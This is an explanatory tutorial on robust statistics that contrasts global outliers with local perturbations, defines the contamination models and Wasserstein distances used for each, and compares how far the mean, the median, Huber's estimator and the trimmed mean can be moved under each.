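# Local perturbations and global outliers: two models of corrupted data and what each implies for learning algorithms

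## A few wrong data points, or all of them slightly wrong

Robust statistics studies data that depart from the assumptions behind a method. It took shape in the 1960s and has new uses in machine learning, where many models learn from data that nobody has checked line by line. Data can go wrong in two ways. Global outliers are a few points that may be wrong by any amount, as when a clerk misplaces a decimal point. A local perturbation makes every point slightly wrong, as when a thermometer reads a tenth of a degree too high. An estimate that stays accurate under one kind of error can be far off under the other.

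### One sample, corrupted in two ways

Suppose an instrument measures the same fixed quantity 1,000 times. The readings are the sample, and the sample size is n = 1,000. Random error scatters the readings around the true value, and their distribution gives the probability that a reading lands in any particular range. Assume this distribution is normal (a bell curve) with variance 1, where the variance is the average squared distance from the centre. For simplicity, let the true value be 0. About 95% of the readings then fall between −2 and 2.

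An estimator is a rule for guessing the unknown quantity from a sample. The mean adds up the readings and divides by n, while the median sorts them and takes the middle one. Even on clean data, both miss the true value slightly because the sample is finite. This error, called sampling noise, shrinks as the sample grows. With the 1,000 readings here, the mean typically misses by about 1/√n, or 0.032, and the median by about 0.040. With 100,000 readings, both figures are ten times smaller. For corrupted data, the bias that matters is the error that remains however large the sample becomes.

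In case A, a recording fault overwrites 50 of the readings, or 5%, with the value 20. The other 950 still average roughly 0, so the mean becomes

(950 × 0 + 50 × 20) / 1,000 = 1.0.

Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, derives the general rule that the mean moves by the fraction of outliers times their average value. If the fault writes 200 instead of 20, the mean moves by 10. The median moves much less. Half of all readings, 500, must lie below it, and since the 50 false values all lie far above, those 500 must come from the 950 good readings. The median is therefore the point b below which a fraction 500/950 = 0.526 of the normal distribution lies, which a table gives as b = 0.066. A false value of 20 million would give the same median as 20, because the median depends only on which side of it the false readings fall. Loh writes the same condition as Φ(b) = 1/(2(1 − ε)),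 where ε is the fraction of outliers and Φ(b) is the share of the standard normal distribution below b.

In case B the instrument has drifted and adds 0.1 to every reading. The sum rises by 100, so the mean rises by 0.1. The order of the readings does not change, so the middle reading also rises by 0.1.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Readings changed | 50 of 1,000 | all 1,000 |
| Average change per reading | about 1.0 | 0.1 |
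| Shift of the mean | about 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Shift of the median | about 0.066 | 0.1 |
| Variance afterwards | about 20 | 1 |

Case B has more changed readings, since every reading is wrong, but the average distance the readings moved is ten times as large in case A. The two theories differ mainly in how they measure corruption.

More readings do not help in either case. With a million readings, the mean's sampling noise is 0.001, but its error in case B is still 0.1, and the median in case A is still 0.066 too high. In case A, switching from the mean to the median cuts the error by a factor of about fifteen. No change of estimator helps in case B, because no calculation on the readings alone can distinguish the shifted readings from clean readings of a quantity whose true value is 0.1. Pittas and Pensia (2024), in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, make the same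 observation for data with many coordinates. If every point may move by ρ, all of them may move by ρ in the same direction, so an error of order ρ is unavoidable. They also note that the sample mean achieves this error.

The last row of the table matters for later methods because global outliers that shift the mean a long way also noticeably raise the variance. Fifty readings at 20 raise it from 1 to about 20, while a uniform shift leaves it unchanged. When each data point has d coordinates, the covariance matrix replaces the variance. This d × d matrix contains the variance of each coordinate and a measure of how far each pair of coordinates varies together. It can be used to compute the variance along any direction in the d-dimensional space, and so to look for the direction in which outliers have stretched the data.

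### What "worst case" means

In the example we know exactly what went wrong, but an analyst with a real data set does not, and a guarantee that held only for false values of exactly 20 would be of little use. The usual approach is therefore to imagine an adversary who corrupts the data. A contamination model defines what the adversary may do, such as replace any 5% of the readings with any values. In the strictest versions, the adversary sees the clean data, knows which estimator the analyst will use, and makes the permitted change that causes the largest error. This is called the worst-case error, and an estimator is good if this error is small.

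An adversary who can see the data can do more damage than the fault in case A, which hit readings without regard to their values. The adversary would overwrite the 50 lowest readings. Because all 50 lost readings were below the median, the median rises to the point with 55% of the clean distribution below it, or 0.126, nearly double the earlier figure. This model is useful even when nobody is malicious, because a bound that holds against the worst permitted change also holds against any accidental fault within the model's limits, such as one caused by a loose cable.

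### Where the errors come from

Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, a survey by one of the founders of the field, lists what he calls gross errors: blunders in measuring, wrong decimal points, copying mistakes, and measurements accidentally taken from a member of a different population. He also collected figures on how often they happen. One engineer put "wild shots" at about 10% of engineering data. A statistician with long experience of industrial data considered anything from under 1% to 20% usual, and mentioned one set of about 3,000 points as a rarity because he could find nothing wrong in it. A spot check of medical data in a clinic found 8–12% wrong values. A comparison between stations found certain errors in 5% of seismogram readings and suspected errors in another 2%. Hampel concluded that 5–10% wrong values are the rule. These figures are old, some were remarks made at meetings,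 and none comes from a systematic survey, but by their measure the 5% in case A is fairly ordinary.

A data set in the same survey shows the effect in real data. In 1905 Cushny and Peebles published measurements of how much two drugs prolonged sleep. Of the ten differences between the drugs, nine lie between 0 and 2.4, most close to 1.3, and the tenth is 4.6. Student used these ten numbers to illustrate his t-test, and textbooks copied them for decades as an example of normally distributed data. Their mean is 1.58 and their median 1.30. Without the 4.6, the mean drops to 1.24. Hampel tried about ten other estimators on the same data, and all gave values between 1.24 and 1.40.

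None of this proves that the 4.6 is a mistake. Hampel (2001) points out in *Robust statistics* that an outlier may be the most important observation in the sample. If a surveyor's reference point suddenly appears in a new position, someone may have misread an instrument, or the ground may have moved. False records can also be deliberate. Pittas and Pensia give data poisoning, in which someone corrupts training data to change the model that learns from it, as a leading source of outliers today. An attacker who can contribute 1% of the records has no reason to keep them plausible unless someone is checking the data.

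Local perturbations are less striking and more widespread. Hampel (1973) called them "local inaccuracies" and gave rounding and grouping as examples. *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on wireless sensing, adds sensor calibration errors and quantization, which occurs whenever a device stores a continuous signal in a limited number of digits. Pittas and Pensia have in mind a set of sensors, each miscalibrated in its own way. A less clear-cut example is Camelyon17, a public collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from five Dutch medical centres. The colours differ between centres because the laboratories stain and scan their slides differently, and this affects every image from a hospital. Whether the difference counts as small depends on how one measures the distance between two images, which makes the model difficult to apply.

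Rounding is a local perturbation that acts differently from the constant offset of case B. If readings centred at 0.4 with variance 1 are each rounded to the nearest whole number, no reading moves by more than 0.5, and the average move is about 0.25. The mean hardly changes, because upward and downward roundings cancel. But the median of the rounded readings is a whole number, in this case 0, because 54% of the original readings lie below 0.5 and only 18% below −0.5. The median is therefore off by 0.4, and a larger sample will not reduce that error. Hampel mentions in passing that rounding can cause "slight inconveniences" with estimators like the median. So the median, which is much more accurate than the mean in case A, can be less accurate when the corruption is local.

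### How one kind came to dominate

Astronomers and others were discarding suspicious observations long before there was a theory of it, and formal rejection rules go back at least to the 1850s. The word "robustness" seems to come from George Box in 1953, according to *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024). John Tukey gave the decisive example in 1960. He mixed a standard normal distribution with a small fraction of readings from a normal distribution three times as wide, and compared two measures of spread. For exactly normal data, the mean absolute deviation is only 88% as efficient as the standard deviation, but it becomes the more efficient of the two once a very small share of the readings come from the wider distribution. Stigler (2010) puts that share at 0.8%. Hampel gives 0.18%, or about two readings in a thousand, and credits the correction to Peter Huber.

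Tukey had shown that the "optimal" procedures were unstable, but he did not define mathematically what makes one distribution close to another. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, recalls that he and Frank Hampel worked this out in the 1960s. In Huber's 1964 model, each observation is good with probability 1 − ε and can otherwise take any value. The model covers only global outliers, and it was simple enough for Huber to derive the best estimator under it exactly.

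Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, based his definition on the Prokhorov distance, which covers both kinds of error. The distance is small when one can pair clean points with corrupted points so that all but a small fraction of the pairs lie close together. In the running example, it is at most 0.05 in case A, where 5% of the readings moved, and at most 0.1 in case B, where none moved further than 0.1. Two years later, Hampel wrote that the distance accounts for both a few arbitrary gross errors and small rounding and grouping effects. But he called local inaccuracies "usually least harmful", and when he ranked the safeguards an estimator should have, he put limiting the damage from gross errors first and limiting the effect of "wiggling" the data second.

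For the next half-century, most of the work followed that ranking. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) describes a large literature centred on Huber's model. Neglecting local perturbation was reasonable for mean estimation, where there is little to add if the sample mean already does as well as any estimator can against small shifts. Outliers posed problems that stayed open for a long time. In high dimensions, the early robust methods either took time exponential in the dimension d or made errors that grew with d, and efficient algorithms appeared only around 2016.

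Two developments outside classical statistics revived interest in local perturbation. The first was optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. It supplies the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the points must travel. By 2015, optimization researchers had begun seeking decisions that perform well for every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the data. The second was the discovery of adversarial examples, inputs altered so slightly that a person would see no difference, yet a trained model misclassifies them. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2024) traces the recent popularity of Wasserstein corruption models to 2018 work on adversarial training, in which a model learns from the worst small perturbation of each example.

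Statisticians then asked how small an error any estimator can guarantee under these models. *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (2025) credits Zhu and colleagues and Liu and Loh, both in 2022, with opening this line of work for means, covariances and linear regression. By 2024 two groups were studying an adversary who may replace a fraction ε of the points and also perturb the rest. This turned out to be harder than either problem alone. Pittas and Pensia explain that outliers ruin the sample mean, while the efficient algorithms for handling outliers rely on the good points having bounded covariance, which a local perturbation can destroy. In the running example, an average change of 0.1 over 1,000 readings allows a total change of 100. An adversary who applies all of it to one reading raises the variance from 1 to about 11 but moves the mean by only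 0.1.

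## How the two kinds of corruption are defined

Both kinds of corruption can be defined by pairing each clean reading with a corrupted one. The number of pairs whose members differ measures outliers, and the distance between the members of each pair measures local perturbation. Such a pairing, called a coupling of a clean distribution P and a corrupted distribution P′, is a joint distribution of two random points, X and X′, in which X on its own follows P and X′ on its own follows P′.

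Most pairs of distributions have many couplings, and the amount of change depends on which one we choose. Suppose the clean readings are 1, 2 and 3 and the corrupted ones are 2, 3 and 4. Pairing them in order moves all three readings by 1. Pairing 2 with 2 and 3 with 3 leaves a single change, from 1 to 4. The average movement is 1 in both pairings, but the fraction of readings changed drops from all of them to a third. We can't tell from the two lists which pairing occurred, so the standard distances use the coupling that gives the smallest value.

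The total variation distance is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that X and X′ differ. The Wasserstein distance W1 is the smallest average distance between them, W2 is the smallest root-mean-square distance, and W∞ is the smallest maximum distance. In the notation used so far, *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift* (Chao and Dobriban, 2023) describes a total variation perturbation by Pr(X ≠ X′) ≤ ε and a W1 perturbation by E‖X − X′‖ ≤ ρ, where E is the average and ‖·‖ is ordinary length.

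Textbooks usually define total variation without couplings, as the largest gap between the probabilities that P and P′ give to the same set of values. This definition is equivalent to the one with couplings. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) prefer the coupling form in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* because it makes total variation a transport cost like the others, one that counts 1 for every point that moves, however short the distance.

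For the two cases of the running example, with infinitely many readings, the distances are as follows.

| Distance | Minimized over couplings | Case A (5% at 20) | Case B (drift of 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | probability that X ≠ X′ | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| W1 | average distance | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| W2 | root-mean-square distance | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| W∞ | largest distance | 18.4 | 0.1 |

The total variation distance is only 0.04, even though the drift changed every reading, because a standard normal curve and the same curve shifted by 0.1 overlap in 96% of their area. Moving 4% of the clean readings from the left side to the right, and leaving the rest alone, would produce the same distribution as the drift. A guarantee that holds for every distribution within total variation 0.05 of the clean one therefore also covers this drift.

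### Outliers, from the weakest model to the strongest

Huber's model is the weakest. Each observation comes from the mixture

P′ = (1 − ε)P + εQ,

where the adversary chooses the distribution Q. The number of outliers is random. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.05 it is typically between 43 and 57. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) introduces a variant with at most εn outliers, to make the model easier to compare with others.

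The total variation ball is larger. It contains every P′ within total variation ε of P, and *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) gives an equivalent form:

P′ = P − εQ₁ + εQ₂.

The adversary can now remove good readings of a chosen kind (Q₁) as well as add bad ones (Q₂). In Huber's model, every range of values keeps at least 95% of its clean probability when ε = 0.05. The lowest 5% of a standard normal distribution lies below −1.645, so most of those readings remain. In the total variation ball, the adversary can replace all of them with huge positive values, which is why the median moved by 0.126 instead of 0.066 in the running example. The adversary in that example looked at the data first, but in a large sample it could do nearly the same damage knowing only P, by overwriting every reading below −1.645.

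In the strong contamination model, the adversary does see the sample. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, define it in this order: nature draws n points from P, the adversary inspects them, removes up to εn, and puts arbitrary points in their place. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* describes the same rule as a total variation bound between two empirical distributions, those of the sample before and after the changes. (An empirical distribution puts weight 1/n on each data point.)

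Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020) point out in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* that the total variation distance between a continuous distribution and a sample from it does not shrink as n grows. It is always 1, because the sample sits on finitely many points, to which the continuous distribution gives probability zero. For the same reason, the clean and drifted samples in case B are at distance 1, although their distributions are at distance 0.04. Bounding the distance between samples makes sense when the adversary edits a given sample and leaves most of it untouched.

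The ordering is also slightly inexact, because an adversary who works on the distribution changes a random number of points, sometimes more than εn, while the strong contamination model allows at most εn changes. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt fix this by letting the number of changes vary as it would under independent coin tosses, which makes the adversary who sees the sample always at least as powerful as the one who works on the distribution. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) instead compares the models after adjusting ε by a small factor.

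### What the adversary knows

An oblivious adversary must choose the corruption before seeing the sample, while an adaptive adversary sees the sample first. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) also distinguishes two models in which the adversary cannot see the sample. In its oblivious model, the adversary may plan the false points jointly, for instance by spacing them evenly, but in Huber's model the false points must be independent of one another.

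With unlimited data, an adversary gains nothing by seeing the sample first, because the sample contains no information beyond P. Zhu and colleagues note that their oblivious and adaptive models then become identical. For finite samples, Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, compare the two models for almost any type of corruption. They assign a weight to each change of x into y and require the average weight per point to be at most 1. If every change has weight 1/ε, the adversary can change a fraction ε of the points. An infinite weight forbids a change, as when an adversary may alter the labels in a training set but not the inputs. Setting the weight to the distance between x and y divided by ρ gives the W1 model, so the definition also covers local perturbations.

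Any algorithm that works against the oblivious adversary can be converted into one that works against the adaptive adversary under the same limits on corruption. The new algorithm takes a larger sample and runs the old one on a random part of it. The adaptive adversary sees the whole sample before corrupting it but does not know which points the algorithm will use, so it loses most of the advantage of seeing the data.

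The bound on the size of the larger sample grows like n⁴, with further factors for the desired accuracy and the number of values a point can take. Some increase is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant cite a test of whether a normal distribution has mean zero that needs n observations when an oblivious adversary adds points and about n^(4/3) when an adaptive one does. They also mention a later result for an infinite set of possible values, in which one learning task is possible with finitely many observations against an oblivious adversary but impossible against an adaptive one. The equivalence is therefore a good reason not to worry much about which adversary a theorem assumes when data are plentiful, but a weaker reason when they are scarce.

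### Local perturbations and how local they are

The local models are also balls. The W1 ball of radius ρ contains every distribution within W1 distance ρ of P, and the W2 and W∞ balls are defined the same way. An average is never larger than a root mean square, which is never larger than a maximum, so W1 ≤ W2 ≤ W∞. For a given ρ, the W∞ ball therefore lies inside the W2 ball, which lies inside the W1 ball.

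Only the W∞ ball limits every point's movement to ρ. A perturbation that is small on average may still produce a few obvious outliers. Under a W1 budget, the adversary can move a fraction δ of the points by ρ/δ and leave the rest unchanged, since the average movement is then ρ. Under a W2 budget, the same fraction can move by ρ/√δ. If ρ = 0.1 and the adversary moves one reading in a thousand, that reading can move by 100 under W1, about 3.2 under W2, and 0.1 under W∞.

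Such points inflate the variance, as in the running example, and can do so without moving the mean. Pittas and Pensia let the adversary move two points by ρn/2 each, in opposite directions. The variance then rises in proportion to ρ²n, so the increase is greater in larger samples.

By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction δ of the points can move by ρ/δ or more, because otherwise the average distance moved would exceed ρ. For every δ, a W1 perturbation therefore moves most points by less than ρ/δ and turns at most a fraction δ of them into outliers.

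In high dimensions it also matters how one measures the movement of a single point. Pittas and Pensia limit the average movement along each direction separately. If the adversary moves xᵢ to x̃ᵢ, their condition is

(1/n) Σ |v · (x̃ᵢ − xᵢ)| ≤ ρ for every direction v of length 1.

This directional perturbation budget limits the average movement along each direction, so it allows larger perturbations than the same limit on their full length would. Suppose the adversary adds independent normal noise with standard deviation ρ to each of d = 10,000 coordinates. Each point moves by about ρ√d = 100ρ, but the average movement along any single direction is only about 0.8ρ, because the noise points a different way for every data point.

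Any perturbation whose average length is at most ρ also satisfies the directional budget, because a point never moves farther along one direction than it does in total. Conversely, Pittas and Pensia state that a perturbation within the directional budget ρ has an average length of at most ρ√d, which is correct up to a constant factor. A point's movement along a direction, averaged over all directions, is at least about 0.8/√d times the full length of its movement, which gives a bound of roughly 1.25ρ√d. The noise example shows that the factor √d cannot be removed. A family of budgets lies between these two, requiring the adversary's movement to be small on average within every k-dimensional subspace. The case k = 1 is the directional budget, and k = d is the bound on the full length.

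### Coordination between points

An adversary who may move every point can also coordinate the movements. Chao and Dobriban distinguish three degrees of coordination. Under a constant shift, all points move by the same vector, of length at most ρ, as in case B. Under an independent shift, the observations are independent draws from a single distribution within distance ρ of P. Under a joint shift, each observation's distribution must be within ρ of P, but the observations may depend on one another. For Wasserstein distances, every constant shift is also an independent shift, and every independent shift is also a joint one.

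In all three models, the adversary may use the true value θ of the unknown quantity. An independent shift might, for example, raise only the readings above θ. A joint shift can also depend on the particular sample, moving every reading in the direction in which the sample mean already errs. Suppose ρ = 0.1, measured by W2, and n = 1,000. The sample mean's typical error is 0.032, and the adversary can add shifts with a typical size of 0.1 that are always in the same direction as that error, for a total of about 0.13. A constant shift of 0.1 is as likely to oppose the sampling error as to reinforce it, and gives a typical error of about 0.105.

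Chao and Dobriban's joint model limits the change in each observation's distribution, whereas Pittas and Pensia limit the total movement in the actual sample. In practice this difference matters less than it seems. One of Chao and Dobriban's examples moves only the smallest reading in the sample. Each reading has a 1/n chance of being the smallest, so a W1 budget of ρ lets the adversary move the smallest reading by ρn, or 100 in the running example. Pittas and Pensia's model allows the same distance when the adversary uses the whole sample's budget on one reading.

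### Neither ball contains the other

Changing one reading out of 1,000 to a million shifts the data by 0.001 in total variation distance and about 1,000 in W1. Since the reading could have moved any distance, no W1 ball, however large, contains even a small total variation ball. But if the data must stay in a bounded region, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, and no two points in it are more than D apart, then W1 is at most D times the total variation distance. This is because the total variation distance is the fraction of the data that has to move, and none of it can move further than D.

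Conversely, a corruption can be small in W1 but large in total variation. Adding 0.1 to each value in a dataset of whole numbers, such as counts, gives a corrupted distribution that has no value in common with the clean one, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, while W1 is 0.1. Adding 0.001 instead would still give a total variation distance of 1.

For smooth distributions, this effect is small in one dimension, as the figure of 0.04 for case B showed, but it grows with the dimension. Let every coordinate be standard normal, and add independent noise with standard deviation ρ = 0.1. The variance of each coordinate rises from 1 to 1.01, and for a single coordinate the total variation distance is about 0.002. Now take a million coordinates, as in a greyscale image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. The average of the squared coordinates is about 1.00 for a clean point and 1.01 for a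 noisy one, with a standard deviation of only about 0.0014. This is enough to tell the two apart almost every time, so the total variation distance is above 0.999. The perturbation still fits within a directional budget of about 0.08, but in the outlier model it amounts to replacing practically the whole data set.

### Definitions that allow both

The simplest combined model lets a fraction ε of the points go anywhere and requires all the others to stay within ρ of where they started. In terms of couplings, it contains every P′ for which some coupling satisfies

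Pr(‖X − X′‖ > ρ) ≤ ε.

Aolaritei and colleagues call this set a Lévy–Prokhorov ball. Their paper uses ε for the distance and ρ for the fraction, the reverse of the notation here. They prove that the adversary can reach every distribution in the ball by first moving all points by at most ρ and then replacing a fraction ε of them. The ball reduces to the total variation ball when ρ = 0 and to the W∞ ball when ε = 0. They also show that in one dimension the two effects on a quantile add up. If 5% of the readings can go anywhere and the rest can move by up to 0.1, the median of a standard normal distribution can rise by 0.126 + 0.1 = 0.226.

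Strassen's theorem makes it possible to recognize such a ball without constructing a coupling. Let U be any set of values, and let U^ρ be the same set enlarged by everything within distance ρ of it. In the form given in *A definition of qualitative robustness for general point estimators, and examples* (2014), the theorem makes two conditions equivalent for any ε, ρ > 0:

- P(U) ≤ P′(U^ρ) + ε for every set U
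- some coupling satisfies Pr(‖X − X′‖ ≤ ρ) ≥ 1 − ε

The coupling implies the inequality because, if X lies in U, then X′ lies in U^ρ unless the pair is one of the exceptions, which have probability at most ε. The converse, that a suitable coupling exists whenever the inequality holds for all sets, is harder to prove.

The Prokhorov distance, on which Hampel based his definition of robustness, combines the two parameters into one. *Almost sure invariance principle for dynamical systems by spectral methods* (2009) defines it as the smallest r for which the inequality holds with ε and ρ both equal to r. A single number is convenient for proving convergence, but it equates a probability with a length. If an instrument's readings are converted from metres to millimetres, a permitted movement of 0.1 becomes 100, while the fraction of outliers stays the same. Keeping the parameters separate makes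 it possible to convert ρ without changing ε.

Nietert and colleagues use a combined model that limits the average movement instead of the maximum. Their outlier-robust Wasserstein distance is

W1^ε(P, P′) = the smallest W1(P″, P′) over all P″ within total variation ε of P.

W1^ε is the W1 distance that remains between P and P′ after replacing a fraction ε of P to bring it as close as possible to P′. Replacing a fraction ε of P′ instead gives the same result. For a sample of n points, W1^ε ≤ ρ means that the adversary may replace εn points and move the others by a total of at most ρn. Pittas and Pensia use the same construction with the directional budget in place of the average length, which allows the adversary more movement in high dimensions.

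Every distribution in the Lévy–Prokhorov ball also satisfies W1^ε ≤ ρ, because if each point moves by at most ρ, the average movement is also at most ρ. The reverse holds only with larger parameters. By Markov's inequality, a distribution with W1^ε ≤ ρ lies in the Lévy–Prokhorov ball that allows a fraction 2ε of outliers and movements of up to ρ/ε for the other points. For ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, this ball allows 10% outliers and movements of up to 2, which is twice the standard deviation of the clean readings.

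## How far the mean, the median and their relatives can be moved

Huber's model lets the adversary choose where the false readings fall. The simplest choice is to put them all at one value x and see how the estimate responds as x varies. Write T(P) for the value an estimator settles on when it has unlimited data from P. Its influence function is

IF(x) = limit, as ε → 0, of [T((1 − ε)P + εδₓ) − T(P)] / ε,

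where δₓ is the distribution with all its probability at x. A small fraction ε of readings at x therefore moves the estimate by about ε · IF(x). Hampel introduced the idea in 1968, under the name "influence curve".

When the true mean is 0, outliers move the mean by their fraction of the data times their average value, so the mean's influence function is IF(x) = x.

The effect of a single reading can also be measured in a real sample. Nagy (2025), in *Robust Statistical Methods*, adds one reading to n others and multiplies the change in the estimate by n + 1. In the sleep data of Cushny and Peebles, adding the suspicious 4.6 to the other nine differences gives about 3.4 for the mean and 0 for the median, which is 1.30 with or without that value.

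### Two sensitivities and a breaking point

One of the two measures that Hampel derived from the influence function is the gross-error sensitivity, which is the function's largest absolute value. As Nagy explains, the worst bias that a small fraction ε of outliers can cause is usually about ε times this value, although the approximation fails for some estimators.

The local-shift sensitivity is the steepest slope of the influence function, the largest value of |IF(y) − IF(x)| / |y − x|. Hampel meant it to capture the effect of "wiggling" the data, and it is directly linked to the Wasserstein distance. Moving a small fraction δ of the readings from x to y removes their influence at x and adds their influence at y, so the estimate changes by about δ(IF(y) − IF(x)). Summed over all the readings, these changes move the estimate by at most about ρ times the local-shift sensitivity when the readings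 move by ρ on average.

Both measures describe small corruptions. The breakdown point describes large ones, and is the smallest fraction of outliers that lets an adversary move the estimate arbitrarily far. It is 0 for the mean, since a single extreme enough reading can move the mean any distance, and 1/2 for the median.

Two compromises between the mean and the median are in common use. The trimmed mean deletes a fixed share of the readings at each end, here 10%, and averages the rest. Huber's estimator keeps every reading but limits its pull. It is the value t that solves

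Σ ψ(xᵢ − t) = 0,

where ψ(u) = u if u lies between −k and k, and ψ(u) is −k or k beyond that. With the threshold k = 1.345, its variance on clean normal data is only about 5% higher than the mean's. The median's is 57% higher.

For a standard normal distribution the four estimators compare as follows.

| Estimator | Gross-error sensitivity | Local-shift sensitivity | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
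| Mean | infinite | 1 | 0 |
| Median | 1.25 | infinite | 50% |
| Huber's, k = 1.345 | 1.64 | 1.22 | 50% |
| Trimmed mean, 10% at each end | 1.60 | 1.25 | 10% |

The mean's influence function is the straight line IF(x) = x, which has slope 1 and no largest value.

If a fraction ε of the readings is at some x above 0, the new median b satisfies Φ(b) = 1/(2(1 − ε)), as in case A of the running example. For small ε the right-hand side is about 1/2 + ε/2. Near the centre, Φ(b) is about 1/2 + 0.399b, where 0.399 is the height of the normal curve at 0, so b is about ε/(2 × 0.399), or 1.25ε. Readings below 0 lower the median by the same amount. The influence function is therefore −1.25 for every negative x and +1.25 for every positive x, and the jump at 0 makes its steepest slope infinite. Moving a reading from just below 0 to just above it affects the median as much as moving it from −20 to 20.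 Chen and Tyler prove that Tukey's median, a multivariate version, also has bounded influence under symmetric distributions.

For Huber's estimator, a fraction ε of readings at x adds about εψ(x) to the average deviation after clipping, and t must rise until that average is 0 again. Raising t slightly lowers the deviation of every reading within 1.345 of the centre by the same amount and doesn't affect readings already clipped. The unclipped readings make up 82.1% of a standard normal distribution, so t rises by about εψ(x)/0.821. Since ψ has a largest value of 1.345 and a steepest slope of 1, the rise in t per unit of ε has a largest value of 1.345/0.821 = 1.64 and a steepest slope of 1/0.821 = 1.22.

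The trimmed mean has an influence function of the same shape. It rises with slope 1/0.8 = 1.25 between −1.28 and 1.28, the points that cut off 10% on either side, and stays constant at ±1.28/0.8 = ±1.60 beyond them. A deleted outlier at the top still has influence because it takes up a place among the deleted readings, so a good reading near 1.28 that would otherwise have been deleted stays in the average.

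With 15% of the readings at one million, the trimmed mean deletes only two-thirds of the false readings and ends up at about 62,500, while Huber's estimator ends up at 0.29. Huber's estimator limits the pull of each reading to 1.345. If the estimate moved far from the good readings, each of them would pull it back with that full force, so the false readings could move the estimate arbitrarily far only if they were at least as numerous as the good ones. The influence function does not show this difference between the two estimators, because it describes only the effect of a vanishingly small fraction of outliers.

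Huber's estimator approaches the median as k shrinks towards 0 and the mean as k grows. Raising k from 0.5 to 2 increases its gross-error sensitivity from 1.31 to 2.10 and reduces its local-shift sensitivity from 2.61 to 1.05. Hampel reports that, for normal data, Huber's estimators are the most efficient possible under a given limit on gross-error sensitivity.

The older remedy of discarding suspicious readings does worse on the slope. Consider a rule that discards every reading more than 3 away from the estimate and averages the rest. Its influence function climbs to about 3 and then drops straight to 0, so a tiny shift in a reading near the cutoff can noticeably change the estimate. Hampel preferred to let the influence decline gradually to zero, which still removes the effect of clear outliers. In simulations he describes, rejection rules did about as well as the best alternatives when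 the gross errors lay far from the rest of the sample. They did considerably worse when the distribution had only slightly more weight than the normal in its flanks, where good and bad readings are hard to separate.

### How a tiny average movement shifts the median

The infinite entry in the table is a statement about slopes, and it does not say how far the median actually moves under a given budget. To find out, suppose the adversary wants to raise the median of a standard normal distribution from 0 to m. Half of all readings must then lie at m or above. The cheapest way to achieve this is to take the readings between 0 and m, which are just short of the target, and push them up to it. The average movement, counting the readings that stay put, is

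∫₀ᵐ (m − x) φ(x) dx ≈ 0.399 · m²/2 ≈ m²/5,

where φ is the normal density, nearly constant over such a short range. With a W1 budget of ρ, the adversary can therefore reach

m ≈ √(5ρ).

For ρ = 0.01, the median can move by 0.22. To do this in a sample of 1,000 readings, the adversary lifts about 89 of them by an average of 0.11, a total movement of 10. The mean rises by exactly 0.01, the most this budget allows.

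The ratio grows as ρ shrinks. At ρ = 0.0001 the median can move by 0.022, more than 200 times the average movement of the readings. Even when ρ is large, the median can move further than the mean. Shifting the median by m requires moving fewer than half the readings, none of them further than m, so the average movement is always below m/2. The median can therefore always move by more than 2ρ.

The median moves this far only because the adversary can use the whole budget on a few well-placed readings. A W2 budget limits this more tightly because it counts squared distances, and the same calculation gives a median shift of m ≈ (7.5ρ²)^(1/3), or 0.09 for ρ = 0.01. Under W∞, the adversary gains nothing by concentrating on a few readings. If no reading rises by more than ρ, at least half the readings are still no higher than the old median plus ρ, so the median rises by at most ρ, which is also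 how far it rises if every reading rises by ρ.

The next table shows these results alongside case A of the running example. The last two columns give the largest shift that a perturbation within the budget can cause.

| Estimator | 5% of readings at 20 | W1 budget of 0.01 | W∞ budget of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Median | 0.066 | 0.22 | 0.010 |
| Huber's, k = 1.345 | 0.086 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
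| Trimmed mean, 10% at each end | 0.089 | 0.013 | 0.010 |

Of the four estimators, the median moves least under outliers and by far the most under a small average perturbation. The two compromises come close to the better figure in every column because their influence functions are bounded and gently sloped. The W1 entry for Huber's estimator follows from its definition, since an average movement of 0.01 can raise the average clipped deviation by at most 0.01, and t then rises by at most 0.01/0.821.

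An accidental fault is unlikely to affect exactly the readings just above the median. But rounding has a fairly similar effect because it moves the readings near the median to a single value, which is why the median moved further than the readings did on average in the earlier rounding example.

### Random noise instead of an adversary

Measurement error is often neither a drift nor a plot. Each reading picks up a little random noise of its own, and much of it cancels. García Trillos, Jaffe and Sen (2025), in *Wasserstein-Cramér-Rao Theory of Unbiased Estimation*, build a theory for this situation that parallels the classical theory of variance. Variance measures how much an estimate would change if someone drew a fresh sample. They ask how much it would change if someone added independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation ρ to the sample already drawn. The sensitivity S is the average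 squared change in the estimate, divided by ρ², as ρ shrinks to 0. For smooth estimators it equals

S(T) = E [ Σ (∂T/∂xᵢ)² ].

Each reading has weight 1/n in the sample mean, so every derivative is 1/n and the sensitivity is n × 1/n² = 1/n. The median of an odd number of readings is the middle reading, so its derivative is 1 for that reading and 0 for the others, and its sensitivity is 1 however large the sample. With an even number, the median is the average of the two middle readings, and the sensitivity is 1/2.

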